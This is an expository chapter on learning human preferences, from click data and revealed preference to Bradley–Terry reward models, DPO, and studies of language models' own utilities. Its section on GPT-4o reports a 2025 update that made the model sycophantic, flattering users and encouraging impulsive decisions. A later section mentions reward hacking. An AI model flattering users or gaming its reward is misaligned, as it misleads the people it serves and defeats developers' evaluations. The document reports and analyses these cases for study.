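The rule depends on how people read a results page, which researchers can check with eye tracking. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had 34 Cornell University students answer ten questions using Google, and got usable eye recordings from 29. Before clicking on the third result, the students had looked at the second in 83 percent of cases and at the first in 74 percent, so they mostly read from the top but sometimes skipped results.

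Five judges then ranked the same results by how promising their summaries looked, without knowing Google's order. When the rule and a judge both ranked a pair, the rule's ordering matched the judge's 80.8 percent of the time. Two judges agreed 89.5 percent of the time, and random guessing would match a judge half the time. The rule therefore provides most of the information that another judge would.

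In a second experiment with 22 students, some participants unknowingly received Google's results with the top two swapped, or with the whole list reversed. Two biases appeared:

- **Trust.** On results pages in the normal order where only one of the top two results received a click, it was the first in 19 of 20 cases when the judges considered the first more relevant. When the judges preferred the second, the click still went to the first in five of seven cases.
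- **Quality.** When the list was reversed, students clicked on results that the judges ranked lower on average (3.27, compared with 2.67 for the other lists). They made do with what they saw.

Neither bias hurt the rule much. It agreed with the judges in 79.6 percent of cases for the swapped lists and 83.0 percent for the reversed ones. Another rule, which prefers a clicked link to an unclicked one just below it, did slightly better in the first experiment, at 84.1 percent. But that rule would have scored 62.4 percent even if users had always clicked the top result, because Google's order was usually sensible. Its agreement with the judges fell to 70 percent on the reversed lists.

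Summaries can also mislead. When judges read the pages themselves, they agreed with the click rule 78.2 percent of the time and with each other 86.4 percent. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007) extended the approach to users who rephrase a search several times, and again found the inferred preferences reasonably accurate.

The participants were small groups of students looking at lists of text links. Random errors in one of every five pairs are tolerable in a log of millions of searches, but a sensational headline will mislead thousands of people in the same direction. The rule also cannot be applied in an app that plays one video after another, because there are no skipped links above the one a person chose.

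### Revealed preference and its consistency test

Economists infer preferences from purchases in much the same way. Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice alone, and complained that much of even the most modern economics still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Purchases, unlike utility, can be observed. They are also more informative than clicks, because prices show what else the buyer could have afforded.

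Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros on rice and beans in each of two weeks. In the first week, rice costs 1 euro a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans.

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Cost of 2 rice + 4 beans | Cost of 4 rice + 2 beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | **10 (bought)** | 8 |
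| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | **10 (bought)** |

In each week, the other week's basket would have cost her 8 euros. In the first week, she could have bought 5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans for her 10 euros, more of both than she bought in the second week. If more is better, her first basket must therefore have a higher utility than her second. The same reasoning applied to the second week gives the opposite ranking, so no utility function that increases with the amounts can satisfy both conditions.

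The general test, which economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), covers any number of purchases. One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The data satisfy GARP if no chain of revealed preferences leads from a basket back to itself with at least one strict link.

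A shopper who maximises an increasing utility function passes the test. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds, so if the data pass, some continuous, increasing utility function explains every purchase. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that this function can also be chosen to be concave, meaning that additional amounts of a good never become more valuable. A computer can run the test quickly using linear programming.

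The proof also constructs the function. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 kilos of rice and 3 of beans in the first week, and 3 of rice and 4 of beans in the second. Each basket costs 10 euros in its own week and 11 in the other. Writing r for rice and b for beans, one function that explains both purchases is

u(r, b) = min(r + 2b, 2r + b)

This is the cost of the basket at whichever week's prices make it cheaper. Both baskets have a utility of 10, and 10 euros could not have bought more utility in either week. But the shopper could not have failed the test with these two purchases, because she couldn't afford either basket in the week when she bought the other. Passing the test is weak evidence of consistency when the data contain few opportunities to be inconsistent.

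The requirement that utility increase is essential, because a function that gives every basket the same number is consistent with any purchases at all. Even so, the test may be too strict for real people, who make small mistakes. Afriat later proposed measuring how badly someone fails it. If we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80 percent of what the shopper spent, the contradiction in the first example disappears, so we can describe her as wasting up to a fifth of her money.

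### Why consistent choices may not show what people value

The test compares purchases only with one another. A person who spends every spare euro on crisps, and regrets it every evening, passes easily.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner likes from what she eats. She has a weakness for Doritos and used to control it by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger ones. It predicts what she will eat very accurately, but she is worse off. They call this an *inversion problem*, in which the designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. Inferring the mental state requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour. More data on what she eats would improve the pantry's predictions but would not show which meals she would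 rather have skipped.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can harm them by maximising the time they spend on it. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the impulsive self may automatically carry on to the next one. The thoughtful self gets to decide whether to leave only if the impulsive self doesn't react.

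Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a viewer enjoys ten videos on average before she has had enough. Each of those is worth 1.5 units to her, later ones are worth nothing, and she could spend the time each video takes on something else worth 1 unit. If each video has a 50 percent chance of drawing her into the next even after she has had enough, she watches 11 videos on average, one more than she wanted, and gains 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 units. If the platform finds videos that are harder to resist and the chance rises to 80 percent, she watches 14 and gains only 1 unit. Measured engagement keeps rising until, at 90 percent, a visit would last 19 videos and leave her 4 units worse off, so her thoughtful self suddenly stops visiting altogether.

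Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform instead improves the videos so that she enjoys 13 before she has had enough, and the chance stays at 50 percent, she watches 14, as in the 80 percent case, but gains 5.5 units. Visit length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The best evidence that this happens outside models is an audit of Facebook that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. The news feed gave a lower rank to posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after allowing for users' interest in what those friends posted. But when researchers asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts, users valued posts by these friends about as much as posts by friends from their own group. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure made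 the bias stronger.

As a partial remedy, the same article suggests comparing quick behaviour, such as clicks, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, and surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what they want. Surveys cost more than recording clicks, but a company could apply the results to similar users. If middle-aged pantry owners regret their Doritos and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently. This assumes that a person's considered answer is closer to her real preference than her behaviour is. That seems right for crisps, though survey answers also depend on how the questions are asked, and people sometimes report the tastes they wish they had.

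### The thumbs-up button and GPT-4o

Explicit feedback can have the same problem. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update it describes added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

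OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and completed the release on 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

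OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is uncertain how much the buttons contributed, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI's more detailed account is explicitly an early assessment. The A/B test's failure is easier to explain. The test relied on thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage, so it measured largely the same momentary approval that the training had rewarded. Such a test will tend to confirm a mistake in the reward. The testers noticed something because they were instead asking whether the model behaved as it should.

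### Choosing the next question

When a program asks questions, it can save the person's time through *active elicitation*, which means choosing each question based on the previous answers.

Suppose the program already knows that going by train is worth 2 to the traveller, and that leaving at a time that suits the transport is worth 1. By her rules, the morning suits a train and the evening suits a flight, so the expensive morning train has a utility of 3. It doesn't know p, the value of a low price, and considers 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 equally likely. It can ask her to compare the expensive morning train with one of three cheap trips:

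| Cheap trip in the question | Its utility | She prefers it if | Chance of that answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening train | p + 2 | p > 1 | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Evening flight | p + 1 | p > 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Morning flight | p | p > 3 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |

If her answers are reliable and q is the chance of one answer, a question yields an expected −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information. This is highest when both answers are equally likely, so the program should first ask about the evening flight, which she prefers under two of the four values of p. Either answer leaves two values of p, and a second question identifies the right one. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the first question yields only about 0.53 bits, and the program needs more questions to be confident.

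But the traveller wants a good trip and doesn't care whether the program knows her utility function. Suppose only the cheap morning flight, worth p, and the expensive morning train, worth 3, still have seats. The program's *regret* is the utility she loses if it recommends the wrong one. Its regret is at most 0.5 if it recommends the train (when p is 3.5), but could be 2.5 if it recommends the flight (when p is 0.5). If the program asks no further questions, it should recommend the train.

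The most informative question may not reduce the worst-case regret. If the traveller says she prefers the cheap evening flight to the expensive morning train, then p + 1 is more than 3, so p is 2.5 or 3.5. The morning flight is then worth either 0.5 less than the train or 0.5 more, and either recommendation could still leave her 0.5 worse off. A program that minimises worst-case regret would instead ask her to choose between the two available tickets, which provides less information about p but removes the regret completely.

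Worst-case regret requires no probabilities, which is useful when a program has no data about a new customer. It requires a common scale for the possible utility functions, fixed here by the values 2 and 1. Without that scale, a loss of 0.5 under one function can't be compared with a loss of 2.5 under another. Worst-case regret can also make the program use up questions guarding against very unlikely tastes.

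### Language models that ask and answer

Answering even well-chosen questions becomes tiring, and language models can take on some of the work. Soumalias and colleagues studied university course allocation. Business schools such as Wharton use a system in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses, but they make mistakes on these forms. An earlier improvement was to also ask students to compare whole timetables.

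In the new system, a student fills in the form and writes one description of what she wants. A neural network estimates her utility function from the form. The system then picks pairs of timetables, and a language model uses her description to choose between them for her. Before each choice, the language model must follow a template and list which of her wishes each timetable meets and which courses complement or duplicate each other. The network learns from about 300 of these choices, and the student receives the timetable it scores highest.

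In simulations, this raised the value of the students' timetables by 19.3 percent compared with using the form alone. Asking the students 20 comparison questions directly raised it by 14.2 percent. The language model's answers were right only about 72 percent of the time, but the training method allows for errors, and the system had hundreds of answers to learn from. Without the template, accuracy fell to about 60 percent and the gain fell to 3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

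The choice of questions mattered too. Random questions gave a gain of 9.9 percent, and a method that sought the most information about the utility function gave only 10.5 percent. As with the last two tickets, it helped to ask about the decision itself. The 19.3 percent gain came from *double Thompson sampling*, which, roughly speaking, draws two plausible utility functions at random and asks about the best timetable under each, so the questions concentrate on timetables the student might want.

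Soumalias and colleagues tested the system only on simulated students. Another language model wrote the descriptions from a complete list of each student's utilities, whereas a real student may forget to mention much of what matters to her. Every course also had unlimited places. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on the form, the gain shrank to 3.9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The main experiments used a small model, though, and in a brief trial a stronger one answered over 80 percent of the comparisons correctly.

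A language model can also ask people about their preferences. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), a language model represents each bidder in an auction of several goods. The classical method identifies the goods a bidder wants by removing them from a bundle one at a time and asking whether the bundle's value has changed. A language model that can ask open questions may learn immediately that a bidder at a farmers' market only likes red fruit, which determines the value of many bundles. The best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with as few as a fifth of the questions the classical method needed.

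Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about general preferences before specific ones. They started from complete profiles of film viewers and removed one fact at a time, beginning with the most specific, such as a favourite director, and ending with the most general, such as a favourite genre. At each step, a larger language model wrote a question that would elicit the removed fact. The smaller model learned the process in reverse, starting from an empty profile and asking about genres before directors. After training, it was better at reconstructing the profiles.

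Both of these studies also used language models to simulate the people who answered. The simulated film viewers looked up each answer in a finished profile and said "I don't know" if it wasn't there. Real viewers may make up an opinion on the spot.

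## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a program that learns from comparisons can't just look for a utility function that agrees with every answer. It needs a model of how utilities lead to choices that vary, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

### Strengths, odds and utilities

In the Bradley–Terry model, every alternative has a positive strength π, and a person chooses x over y with probability

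π(x) / (π(x) + π(y))

A trip with strength 3 therefore beats a trip with strength 1 three times out of four. If the utility of a trip is the natural logarithm of its strength, u(x) = ln π(x), the same probability is

σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities, and this difference is the logarithm of the odds. Equal utilities give even odds, and a difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of choosing the better trip.

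Ernst Zermelo used the formula for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of arriving at it. In one of them, a person's impression of each alternative is its utility plus a random error, and she picks whichever impresses her more at that moment. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, give the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed errors give a rival model that goes back to Louis Thurstone in 1927, and the two usually fit data very similarly.

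Another approach assumes that odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 that a person picks x over y, and 3 to 1 that she picks y over z, they must be 6 to 1 that she picks x over z. This lets a program predict choices that nobody has observed, but it is a strong assumption. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a train or a flight. If the railway offers an identical train for one euro less, she will take the cheaper train almost every time, say at odds of 99 to 1. The model then implies that she would also choose the cheaper train over the flight at 99 to 1, although one euro would hardly change her mind about flying. Under this model, a reliable choice implies a large difference in utility, but the difference may be small and obvious.

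### Fitting the traveller's weights

If every trip has its own strength, a program can't estimate the strength of trips the traveller has never compared. It can instead fit her earlier utility function, with weights p for a low price, t for going by train and s for leaving at a time that suits the transport. Only the attributes on which two trips differ affect the comparison. The cheap evening flight and the expensive morning train both leave at a suitable time, so the flight's utility minus the train's is p − t.

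Suppose she makes 20 choices in each of three pairs:

| First trip | Second trip | Difference in utility | First trip chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap evening flight | Expensive morning train | p − t | 14 times | ln(14/6) = 0.85 |
| Morning train | Evening train, same price | s | 15 times | ln(15/5) = 1.10 |
| Evening train | Evening flight, same price | t − s | 12 times | ln(12/8) = 0.41 |

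The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability that they give to the observed choices. If the traveller picked the first trip k times out of n, and d is the difference in utility, that pair contributes σ(d)^k × (1 − σ(d))^(n − k), apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. The program multiplies these terms together and looks for the weights that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivatives to zero gives one equation for each weight:

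Σ (k − n σ(d)) × (difference in that attribute) = 0

The expression in the first bracket is the number of times she chose the first trip minus the number the model expects. This procedure is called *logistic regression*, here without a constant term and with attribute differences as the inputs. As Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain, any method for training a linear classifier can use the same inputs, because ranking trips by a weighted sum is equivalent to classifying their differences as positive or negative.

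With three pairs and three weights, the program can make every bracket zero by setting each pair's utility difference equal to its observed log-odds. This gives s = 1.10, t = 0.41 + 1.10 = 1.50 after rounding, and then p = 0.85 + 1.50 = 2.35.

The weights satisfy t > s > 0 and p > 0, so they agree with her declared rules, though the fitting did not require this. A traveller who chooses the evening train over the flight with probability 60 percent would choose the flight more often in about one in eight sets of 20 choices. The weights fitted to those sets would contradict her rule that she prefers the train.

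The results are easier to read as strengths. At a high price, the morning flight has a strength of 1, the evening flight 3, the evening train 4.5 and the morning train 13.5. A low price multiplies each of these by 10.5. The traveller has never compared the cheap morning flight with the expensive morning train, but the model predicts that she would choose the flight with probability 10.5 / (10.5 + 13.5), or about 0.44. The fit in fact settles all six pairs that her declared rules left open:

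| Cheap trip | Expensive trip | Chance that she picks the cheap trip |
|---|---|---|
| Evening flight | Evening train | 0.88 |
| Evening train | Morning train | 0.78 |
| Morning flight | Evening flight | 0.78 |
| Evening flight | Morning train | 0.70 |
| Morning flight | Evening train | 0.70 |
| Morning flight | Morning train | 0.44 |

I would not put much trust in the last row.

With only 20 choices per pair, a 95 percent confidence interval for that probability runs from about 16 to 76 percent. The prediction also assumes that a suitable time is worth as much to her on a flight as on a train, but she has only compared times for trains. If she didn't care when she flew, the same data would give 0.70 instead of 0.44 and reverse the ranking. Because three weights fit three pairs perfectly, these data can't test the assumption, but adding a choice between a morning and an evening flight could.

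Doubling all three weights would leave every exchange rate between attributes unchanged but make her predicted choices more consistent, so the weights reflect her consistency as well as her tastes. If she had picked the morning train all 20 times, no finite value of s would be best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) studies when this happens. If each alternative has its own score, the estimates are finite only if every way of dividing the alternatives into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. Designers usually avoid the problem by adding a penalty for large weights.

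The Plackett–Luce model uses the same strengths to explain whole rankings. It assumes that a person picks a first choice, then a second from the remaining alternatives, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. For three expensive trips, the chance that the traveller ranks the morning train first, the evening train second and the evening flight third is 13.5/21 × 4.5/7.5, or about 39 percent.

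### Reward models and direct preference optimization

AI companies fit the same model to comparisons between a chatbot's answers, with a neural network in place of the three weights. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe. A language model reads a prompt and an answer, and developers train its output at the last word or symbol to serve as the score r. They discard the outputs at all earlier positions. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the training program tries to reduce the loss

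−ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice, so minimising the total loss maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point less, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. The labels come from human annotators, another language model, or both.

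The scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because the training data never compare answers to different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), by contrast, calls such scores absolute assessments of quality, which developers can use to filter out images below some threshold. A threshold can work within a single prompt, but it works across prompts only if the network happens to score them on a common scale, which the loss doesn't require.

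*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, does not need a separate reward model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning adjusts a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally its own earlier version. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the ideal result multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β controls the penalty for moving away. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so developers can use the language model's own probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of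 the rejected one, the difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, which corresponds to a 53 percent chance that the chosen answer is preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, but left open how well the method generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward function.

### When no set of scores fits

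Suppose a traveller chooses trip A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so the first two results imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the observed odds are 2 to 1 for C over A. When all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted model gives the trips equal scores and predicts a 50 percent chance for every choice, because the best fit makes each trip's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, and every trip wins half of its comparisons. More choices in the same proportions would not change these scores. A traveller who was indifferent between the trips would get the same scores, even though this traveller's choices follow a clear pattern.

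*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the general case, without assuming that people have underlying scores. It proves that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the choice probabilities closest to those in the data, among all those the model can express. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, averaged over the pairs according to how often each appears in the data. If the model can express the true probabilities, enough data will recover them for every pair that people compare.

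If it can't, the result depends on which pairs the designer chose to collect. In the example, if nobody asks the traveller to choose between A and C, the fit ranks A above B and B above C, making A the clear favourite. It predicts that she will choose A over C 80 percent of the time, but she would actually do so 33 percent of the time. If the data also include her choices between A and C, the fit gives no favourite, even though the person is the same.

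Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is safe to use if the winning and losing answers to a given prompt come from two independent sources, as when a developer draws good answers from one generator and bad answers from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the winners and its frequency among the losers. Developers who create each winner by editing the corresponding loser violate this condition, so the model may not suit their data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since data collected in other ways can have the same choice probabilities. It is also hard to test on data as complex as text.

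An experiment with artificial data confirmed the theory. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores learned from the original data and from the altered data were both close to that best fit. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but was still 6.6 on the altered data.

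### Margins and connectivity

Even when the model is right, a program learns much more from some sets of comparisons than from others. In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, two quantities determine how much data the program needs. One is the *margin* of a pair, the true difference between the scores of its two options. The program ranks the pair correctly as long as its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin. The traveller's preference for an evening train over an evening flight has a margin of only 0.41, so it takes far more choices to establish than her preference for a low price, which has a margin of 2.35.

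*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link the alternatives. If the traveller only compares trains with trains and flights with flights, no number of these comparisons will determine t. A single choice between a train and a flight would connect the two groups, but the estimate of t would depend entirely on that choice. When each alternative has its own score, connectivity is the Fiedler value from graph theory, which is zero if the comparisons fall into separate groups.

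Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy that depends on both margin and connectivity. For any threshold k, the share of pairs ranked correctly is at least the share with a margin of k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity). Halving k therefore quadruples the penalty, while more data shrinks it. The limit describes the worst case, and a program may do much better.

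In the simulations, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was poor, but good connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was low when the losing answers were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Choosing the losing answers to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these, UltraFeedback:

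| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

SHP had higher accuracy than the two datasets below it despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. However, those two contain many comparisons about safety, whereas the test covers general requests. Four datasets are also very few, and the last two rows don't fit the theory, since HH-RLHF has the larger margin and better connectivity but lower accuracy, though the difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, so accuracy measures agreement with that model and not directly with people.

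A designer can compute connectivity before training, given test cases that represent how people will use the system. The true margins are unknown because they depend on the scores to be learned.

### Learning the relation and counting votes

A program that learns the preference relation directly, with a separate estimate for each pair, would get all three probabilities in the traveller's cycle right. But if an application needs a ranking, adding up the votes produces the same three-way tie as the Bradley–Terry fit.

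This flexibility requires more data. In label ranking, where alternatives have names but no attributes, Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a method that trains one classifier for each pair, or m(m − 1)/2 classifiers for m alternatives. Treating the eight trips this way would take 28 classifiers and, at 20 choices per pair, 560 choices, compared with 60 for the three weights. The classifier for the cheap morning flight and the expensive morning train could not be trained until somebody had chosen between those two trips. A single classifier that receives the attributes of both trips can generalise to new pairs, but it still has to learn from examples much of what we assume when we fit a utility function.

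A reward model can also rank 100 new answers by computing 100 scores, whereas a full vote on every pair requires 4,950 comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot that plays characters, uses both scores and comparisons. Its developers trained one model to score answers separately and another to pick the better of two answers. They randomized the order of the two answers so that the second model couldn't rely on position. Only the separate scores guided the chatbot's training, but the developers used both models to evaluate the results, which can expose *reward hacking*, in which a chatbot learns to raise its score without giving better answers. But both models learned from the same kind of preference data, so they may share some mistakes.

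### When a favourable comparison lowers a score

If a traveller says she prefers trip a to trip b, we would expect the program to raise its score for a, or at least not lower it. Researchers call this property *monotonicity*. The Bradley–Terry model has it when each alternative has its own score and the program penalises large scores. But this model gives every trip that nobody has compared a score of zero. The program can use attributes to score new trips instead, but it can then lose monotonicity.

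*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-attribute example, adapted here to trips. Suppose a program gives one weight to hours of waiting and another to free wifi, and both weights start at zero. Trip a has one hour of waiting, trip b has two, and trip c has wifi and no waiting. When the traveller says she prefers a to b, the program lowers the weight for waiting, perhaps to −1. Trip a now scores −1, b scores −2 and c still scores 0, so a has fallen below c because the traveller preferred it to b.

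Fageot and colleagues worry that people who notice this will distrust the program, withdraw honest answers or give tactical ones. But the program seems to be right in this example, because the traveller has revealed that she dislikes waiting, which is a reason to rate every trip that involves waiting lower. The result is harder to defend when the attributes are numbers that a neural network has assigned to videos or texts, because people may be unable to say what the two alternatives have in common.

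The proposed repair limits how alternatives can share information. In its simplest form, each alternative belongs to one class, as a YouTube video belongs to a channel, and its score is the sum of a class score and an individual score. A comparison that favours a over b then does not lower a's score. If a and b come from different channels, the comparison raises the score of a's channel and lowers the score of b's channel. If they come from the same channel, the channel scores cancel and only the individual scores change.

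Fageot and colleagues prove monotonicity for a larger family called *diffusion embeddings*. In their analogy, each comparison pumps heat from the loser to the winner, and some of the heat spreads to similar alternatives. The designer may also tell the program in advance which alternatives belong to the same class and should have similar scores. In simulations with 20 alternatives, adding classes greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy, though the simulated preferences did depend on the classes. The guarantee doesn't cover attributes that come in amounts, like the hours of waiting, so a designer who needs them has to accept that winning a comparison may sometimes lower an alternative's score.

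Language models are even less likely to be monotone. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with DPO and recorded the scores before and after each step. The chosen answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. They also prove a weaker guarantee for DPO and many related methods. If training has reached a stable optimum, adding a comparison with a very small weight doesn't shrink the score gap between its chosen and rejected answers.

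Both answers can still become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 1 percent, and training reduces the chosen answer to 0.8 percent and the rejected one to 0.4 percent. The chosen answer is now twice as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But 0.8 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be worse than either.

### One utility scale or several

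Researchers have also fitted utility functions to language models' own choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, presenting each pair several times in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each state has an average utility and its own amount of random variation.

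The larger the language model, the better a single utility scale predicted its choices in pairs held back for testing. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent value systems and used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

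*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questions whether one scale is enough. The researchers had seven language models with downloadable weights compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, order and labels of the options.

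Their test relies on a property of models with one utility per item and the same kind of independent error for every item. In such a model, if x has at least a 50% probability of beating y, and y has at least a 50% probability of beating z, then the probability that x beats z must be at least the larger of those two. In nearly all cases, the language models violated this rule more than chance could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

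Chawla and colleagues propose that each choice comes from one of several consistent orderings. This old idea from voting theory can explain the traveller's cycle. If a third of her choices follow the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds of the time she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although no single ordering contains a cycle. The researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, with some chance of a random answer, and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted choices at least as well as a single model. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

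Several orderings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. One ordering recovered from DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities, while the model's main ordering ranked it 41st. The difference looks like confusion about a fact. In the moral dilemmas, the orderings were sometimes easier to interpret as values, at least for the human answers that the researchers analysed the same way. An ordering that protected children and pregnant women accounted for 59 percent of the human choices, and one that favoured people of high status accounted for 26 percent.

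The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of random variation differ between outcomes, so their model can break the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, though it can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete. They also found the most consistent choices in the largest models, while Chawla and colleagues used fairly small ones, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. For one of these, Gemma 4 31B, a single ordering was enough to describe its choices about everything except jokes.

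A single scale may therefore describe some language models well on some subjects, but a good average fit isn't enough to show that it does. If GPT-4o's choices came from several orderings, the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives could be an average that matches none of them. The evidence for several orderings isn't conclusive either, because errors correlated across items could produce similar patterns. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the choices.

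## Learning preference rules from comparisons

A program can look for rules that reproduce a traveller's choices instead of fitting weights to them. She can then read the rules, such as "compare prices first, then the means of transport". The program may also need fewer comparisons, provided that her preferences have the form it assumes.

### Why a restricted language needs less data

With four two-valued attributes, there are about 2 × 10¹³ possible rankings of the 16 alternatives, and only 384 of them are lexicographic. A comparison has two possible answers, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining rankings. Finding the right ranking can therefore take at least 45 comparisons if any ranking is possible, and at least nine if only lexicographic rankings are.

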